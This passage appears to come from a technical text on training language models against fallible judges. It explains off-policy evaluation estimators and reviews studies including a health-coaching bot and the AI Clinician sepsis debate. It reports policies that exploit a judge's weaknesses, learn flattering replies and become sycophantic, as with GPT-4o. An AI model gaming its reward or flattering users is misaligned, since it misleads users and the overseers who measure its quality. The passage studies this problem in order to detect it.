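Rewriting the instructions helped with stories but not with plans, and later rewrites added little in either task. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, as long as it learned from the critiques. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores on stories was exploited within 200 updates of every correction, although it had as much data as the best fine-tuned judge. A judge that received critiques without scores did as well as one that received both.

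Ye and Benton also trained the original Qwen model again against judges saved from different rounds, without further corrections. Training against the second or third judge recovered the full gain, but training against the first, which had learned only from critiques of the starting model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting model's, but the later two stayed more accurate as the policy changed. This suggests that fresh answers matter, though the later judges had also learned from more critiques, so freshness may not explain the whole difference.

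Even with these savings, experts still have a lot of work to do. The full gain for stories took roughly 50,000 assessments, and the 80% result took about 7,500. Chen and colleagues paid about $3.50 per expert annotation. At that rate, the assessments would cost about $175,000 and $26,000, respectively, and a thorough critique of a story might well cost more. Fine-tuning on too few critiques made the judge agree less with the expert than before, so a much smaller budget could make the judge worse.

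The larger uncertainty is whether a language model is a realistic substitute for a human expert. The same Claude model supplied the critiques and measured the final quality, so a recovery of 100% means that Claude scored the policy as highly as one trained directly on Claude's scores. If both policies exploited the same weakness in Claude, readers could not tell from the percentage. Human experts may also disagree more with one another. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the differences between the fine-tuned and uncorrected judges are probably too large to be due to chance.

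### When each arrangement is preferable

Online training is better when the judge stays accurate on unfamiliar answers, as a program that checks mathematics does. Collecting fresh samples periodically gives nearly the same results and is often more convenient. A weak model may benefit from training first on logged answers better than its own, as Zephyr did.

Without such a judge, training in rounds is attractive if experts can assess new answers within minutes or hours, as they can with stories and research plans. The developer needs enough money for thousands of critiques and should reserve some of the experts' time for detecting a fall in quality.

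A fixed log is better when nobody can assess new answers soon enough or try them safely. Medical advice is an example if its effects take months to appear and an untested reply could injure a patient. The log must then contain good answers with roughly correct labels, and the training method must keep the policy close to them. The developer gives up the chance of finding reply E in return for a lower risk of rewarding reply D.

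## Measuring improvement without a reliable judge

A judge too unreliable to train against is also too unreliable to show that training worked. If the judge overrates praise, a developer who checks with it will see scores improve after the policy learns to give the flattering reply C. Another language model is a better check only if it doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

Testing a finished policy takes far fewer judgments than training one. A developer who can't afford 100,000 expert judgments for training may be able to afford a few hundred for testing. The logged data can also provide a cheaper estimate of the policy's quality first, because it already contains people's reactions to thousands of answers.

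### Scoring a new policy on old answers

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from a log that another policy produced. Kreutzer and colleagues note that companies already use interaction logs mainly for one-off assessments, such as deciding whether to replace a system. The average of the logged feedback describes only the old policy, though. To assess a new one, *importance sampling* reweights the feedback, with the same weights that some training methods use:

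estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π0(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

For the café policy that gives A 3.5% of the time, B 96.4% and C 0.1%, each logged A gets a weight of about 0.06, each B 3.21 and each C 0.01. If the log contains the replies in their expected proportions and the feedback equals true quality, the estimate is 0.69, which is correct.

Real logs depart from the expected proportions. Suppose a log of 100 entries happens to contain 54 copies of A, 36 of B and 10 of C. The estimate is then 0.83, although no reply is better than 0.7. The *self-normalised* estimate avoids such results by dividing by the total weight:

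estimate = Σ *w*ᵢ *r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

For the same 100 entries, this gives 0.69. A self-normalised estimate cannot exceed the highest reward in the log. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

The *doubly robust* estimate adds a reward model:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*r̂*(*x*ᵢ, π) + *w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ))]

Here *r̂*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's prediction for one answer, and *r̂*(*x*, π) is its average prediction for the answers the new policy would give. The second term corrects the prediction wherever the log contains real feedback. Suppose the reward model predicts A and C correctly but predicts 0.6 for B instead of 0.7. Its predictions alone would give an estimate of 0.60 for the café policy. With the correction from the same 100 entries, the estimate is 0.71.

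*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) explains that the doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are accurate. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the multi-step version as "guided importance sampling" because the model guides the weighted estimate without replacing it.

The three estimates need different things from a log:

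| Estimate | Recorded probabilities | An answer missing from the log | Hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Must be accurate | Counts as a reward of zero | Must be absent |
| Self-normalised | Must be accurate, except for an error that multiplies all of them equally | Drops out of the average | Must be absent |
| Doubly robust | Can be wrong if the reward model is accurate | Gets the reward model's prediction | Must be absent |

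Estimates of a policy's quality can differ widely when the log lacks the answers the policy gives. If a policy always gives D and the log contains no D, importance sampling estimates its quality at 0, and the self-normalised formula divides zero by zero. The doubly robust estimate is whatever the reward model predicts for D, which could be 0.95.

Unrecorded causes, such as the difficulty of a task, confound all three estimates. The doubly robust estimate doesn't correct for this, because a reward model trained on the same log will learn the confounded relationship too.

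None of these three formulas corrects the feedback itself, so all three would score the policy that learned to flatter, which gives C 95% of the time, at about 0.89 instead of 0.42.

### Effective sample size

The weights also determine how much of the log contributes to the estimate. The *effective sample size* is

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of log entries, *n*, if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single entry has all the weight. For a large log it is close to *n*/*C*, where *C* is the earlier measure of how poorly the log covers the new policy. For the policy that gives B 96.4% of the time, *C* is about 3.1, so 1,000 logged replies carry roughly as much information as 320 fresh ones would, which is still plenty.

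The effective sample size shrinks much faster for conversations, because the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If each of five turns reduces it by a factor of 3.1, the whole conversation reduces it by a factor of 3.1⁵, or about 286. A thousand logged conversations then have an effective sample size of about 3.5. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.02 with 320 observations but 0.21 with 3.5, which is larger than the difference in quality between replies A and B.

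More elaborate estimators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Statistically Efficient Variance Reduction with Double Policy Estimation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that sampling error affects every method that uses these weights, including self-normalised and doubly robust ones.

A large effective sample size doesn't mean the estimate is right. The policy that learned to flatter has an effective sample size of about 110 in a log of a thousand, because C is a common reply, but this gives a fairly precise estimate of C's popularity rather than its quality.

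### A health coach with seven users

With real text, even the figure of 320 is optimistic, because two policies can give very different probabilities to the same exact wording. One solution is to evaluate a few recorded decisions instead of whole texts. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) does this for a health coach that analyses data from people's wearable devices. The study keeps the underlying language model fixed and compares rules for choosing, at each turn, which tool to use (web search, code, email or none) and whether to answer briefly or in detail.

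Seven students used the coach in 23 sessions. They rated 280 of its 350 responses from one to five stars, a much higher share than ordinary chatbot users rate.

The coach had not recorded the probabilities of its decisions, so Ozolcer and Bae reconstructed them. They trained one model to predict the choice of tool and another to predict the style, using features of the conversation and the user. They then multiplied the two predicted probabilities to estimate the probability of each decision. They capped importance weights at 50. To correct for missing ratings, they also estimated how likely users were to rate each response.

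In Ozolcer and Bae's diagnostics, at most 0.29% of turns had weights that reached the limit. But the predicted probabilities for tools differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for style. An error of that size can more than double a decision's weight, for example if the coach chose a tool 30% of the time and the model predicts 14%. They don't report an effective sample size.

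They compared four rules. Satisfaction is in standard deviations, and the total combines all the rewards, with weights that depend on the user's health literacy (the ability to find and use health information):

| Rule | Tool results and engagement | Satisfaction | Weighted total, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
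| Use simple triggers | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Adjust the triggers for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the best total score. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower than with never using one, and the score for tool results and engagement was 0.3 lower. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that developers should report results for each group, because an average can hide such harm.

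That advice is sound, but this study is weak evidence for the particular pattern. With seven users in four groups, each group averages fewer than two people, so the harm may reflect one or two people's reactions. Which rule wins also depends on the weights used in the total score. Always using a tool scored lowest on tool results and engagement, and lower on satisfaction than never using one.

The estimates also treat each turn separately. This avoids multiplying weights across a conversation, but it ignores the effect of a decision on later turns. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge this and don't claim to measure the value of a whole conversation. They consider the method stable enough to guide changes without new user trials, but that seems premature with seven users.

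### The AI Clinician

Much larger logs can also mislead. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned from about 17,000 intensive care admissions. Every four hours, the system assigned a patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 dose combinations.

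They then evaluated it on the records of 79,073 other admissions. The self-normalised method estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9, on a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival. Patients whose doses matched the AI's recommendations also had the lowest mortality. Imperial College London publicised the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

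In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the model built by Komorowski and colleagues, the published results scored a policy of never giving either treatment higher than the doctors. This is odd because nobody believes that doctors should leave all sepsis patients untreated.

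Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had already explained how this happens in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it. If a policy always recommends the same treatment in a given state, a patient's record gets a weight of zero as soon as the doctors do anything else. For a policy of never treating, the only records left are those of untreated patients, who were less ill to begin with.

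Gottesman and colleagues trained their own policy on similar records, with the same numbers of patient states and dose combinations. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight, and those patients had unusually short stays. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight. The effective sample size can be no larger than these counts, and it is smaller if the non-zero weights are unequal.

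Jeter and colleagues add that difficult cases can have little effect on the AI's score. If a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. It hardly counts against an AI that would have treated the patient differently, because the evaluation then gives that patient's record almost no weight. They also trained a similar system, and it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of low blood pressure.

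Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. They agree that the estimate for never treating is misleading, but argue that their AI doesn't have the same advantage because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They also report that in over two-thirds of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

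The reply shows that the AI wasn't simply withholding treatment, but not that the log covered whole courses of treatment. A log can cover a single decision reasonably well if doctors make it 5% of the time, but five such decisions in a row would occur about three times in ten million if they were independent.

The finding that mortality was low when doctors' doses matched the policy's is also weak evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew similar curves for their own policy, for one that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. All three had roughly the same shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will produce this pattern.

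Doctors may also have acted on signs that nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, lists doctors' intuition as one unrecorded influence and recommends treating most of these systems' outputs as hypotheses to test.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and needed prospective testing. Later studies have moved towards that:

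- *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how the advice affected clinicians' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios.
- The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a trial in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, where the doctors on duty did not see the recommendations.
- Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the system in real time beside patients in four intensive care units.

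These designs can test safety, acceptability and whether the technology works in a hospital, but they cannot establish that patients are more likely to survive.

### Checking a log estimate against experts

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an estimate from records with experts' opinions for another sepsis system. The study first used the self-normalised method on 6,928 patients and estimated that the AI's policy was 2.97 points better than the doctors' overall. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it estimated that the AI's policy was 2.98 points worse, although the uncertainty was large enough that the policy could have been as good as the doctors' or better. The gap between these patients and the rest was statistically significant.

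They then chose six complex cases. Five specialists rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and 228 doctors made decisions, with the type of advice assigned at random. Doctors without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47% of the time. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have meant choosing one 32% of the time. Yet doctors who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56% of the time, apparently because it made them reconsider. They often improved on poor advice. The difference between them and doctors without advice could be due to chance.

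Both the specialists' ratings and the records indicate that the AI was weaker on complex cases. But estimating how good the AI's own decisions were could not have predicted how well doctors would do with its help. The same applies to a chatbot's advice, which people can ignore or adapt. Sivaraman and colleagues caution that both estimated mortality and specialists' ratings are imperfect substitutes for patients' survival.

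### Tests that use new answers

Every alternative to a log estimate requires the new policy to produce answers, and most require someone to read or use them:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert comparison | Faults that a specialist can see, including unjustified refusals | Effects on users, and mistakes that experts share | Hundreds of expert readings |
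| Randomised trial with users | Whether the new policy changes users' reactions or behaviour | Harm that users don't notice | Thousands of conversations, and the risk to users |
| Delayed outcomes | Pleasant advice that turns out badly | Effects on people whom nobody can trace | Months or years of waiting |
| Checkable tasks that resemble the real one | Lost skills and factual errors | Qualities that the check leaves out | Designing the tasks, which are then cheap to reuse |

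In a blind comparison, experts see unlabeled answers from the old and new policies in random order. If experts really prefer the new policy 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At the roughly $3.50 per document that Chen and colleagues paid, having one expert read both answers in each pair would cost about $1,400. Detecting a preference of 55% would take nearly 800 pairs.

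Developers can also test the expert review itself, much as the policy of never treating exposed a fault in the sepsis evaluation. They could plant errors in some answers, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and count how many the experts catch. If the experts miss most of them, their approval of the new policy doesn't show that it is safe.

Even a good comparison becomes less reliable when a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose they train ten versions that are all as good as the old policy and run 200 comparisons on each. The highest win rate among the ten will average about 55% by luck alone. The chosen version therefore needs a new set of comparisons.

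A randomised trial assigns users to the old or new policy by chance, which removes the kind of hidden causes that affect logs. Ratings are so rare that a trial relying on them needs many turns. If users rate 0.6% of turns, as Cider Chat's users did, collecting 400 ratings per policy takes about 67,000 turns for each. Randomisation also doesn't improve the measure itself, so it wouldn't have exposed the sycophancy that OpenAI's users liked in GPT-4o.

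Following users for longer addresses this, especially if they were randomly assigned to policies. But in a two-year study of café owners, those whose cafés failed may be harder to reach. If half the cafés survive, and 80% of their owners respond compared with 40% of the other owners, the survival rate among respondents will be 67%. This could distort the comparison between two policies if unsuccessful users of one are more likely to stop responding than those of the other.

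To make medical conversation checkable, a developer could have an actor play a patient with a known condition and count how many important facts the model finds out. For research planning, the model could plan experiments that are finished but unpublished. A program or an assistant can check a long story for contradictions but can't check whether it is moving.

These tests can reveal damage that a judge misses, such as the fall in mathematics accuracy when Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on open-ended requests. A good result is less informative, because the real task may depend on something the test leaves out. For example, public tests of sycophancy often failed to detect the harmful behavior that Williams and colleagues' chatbots had learned.
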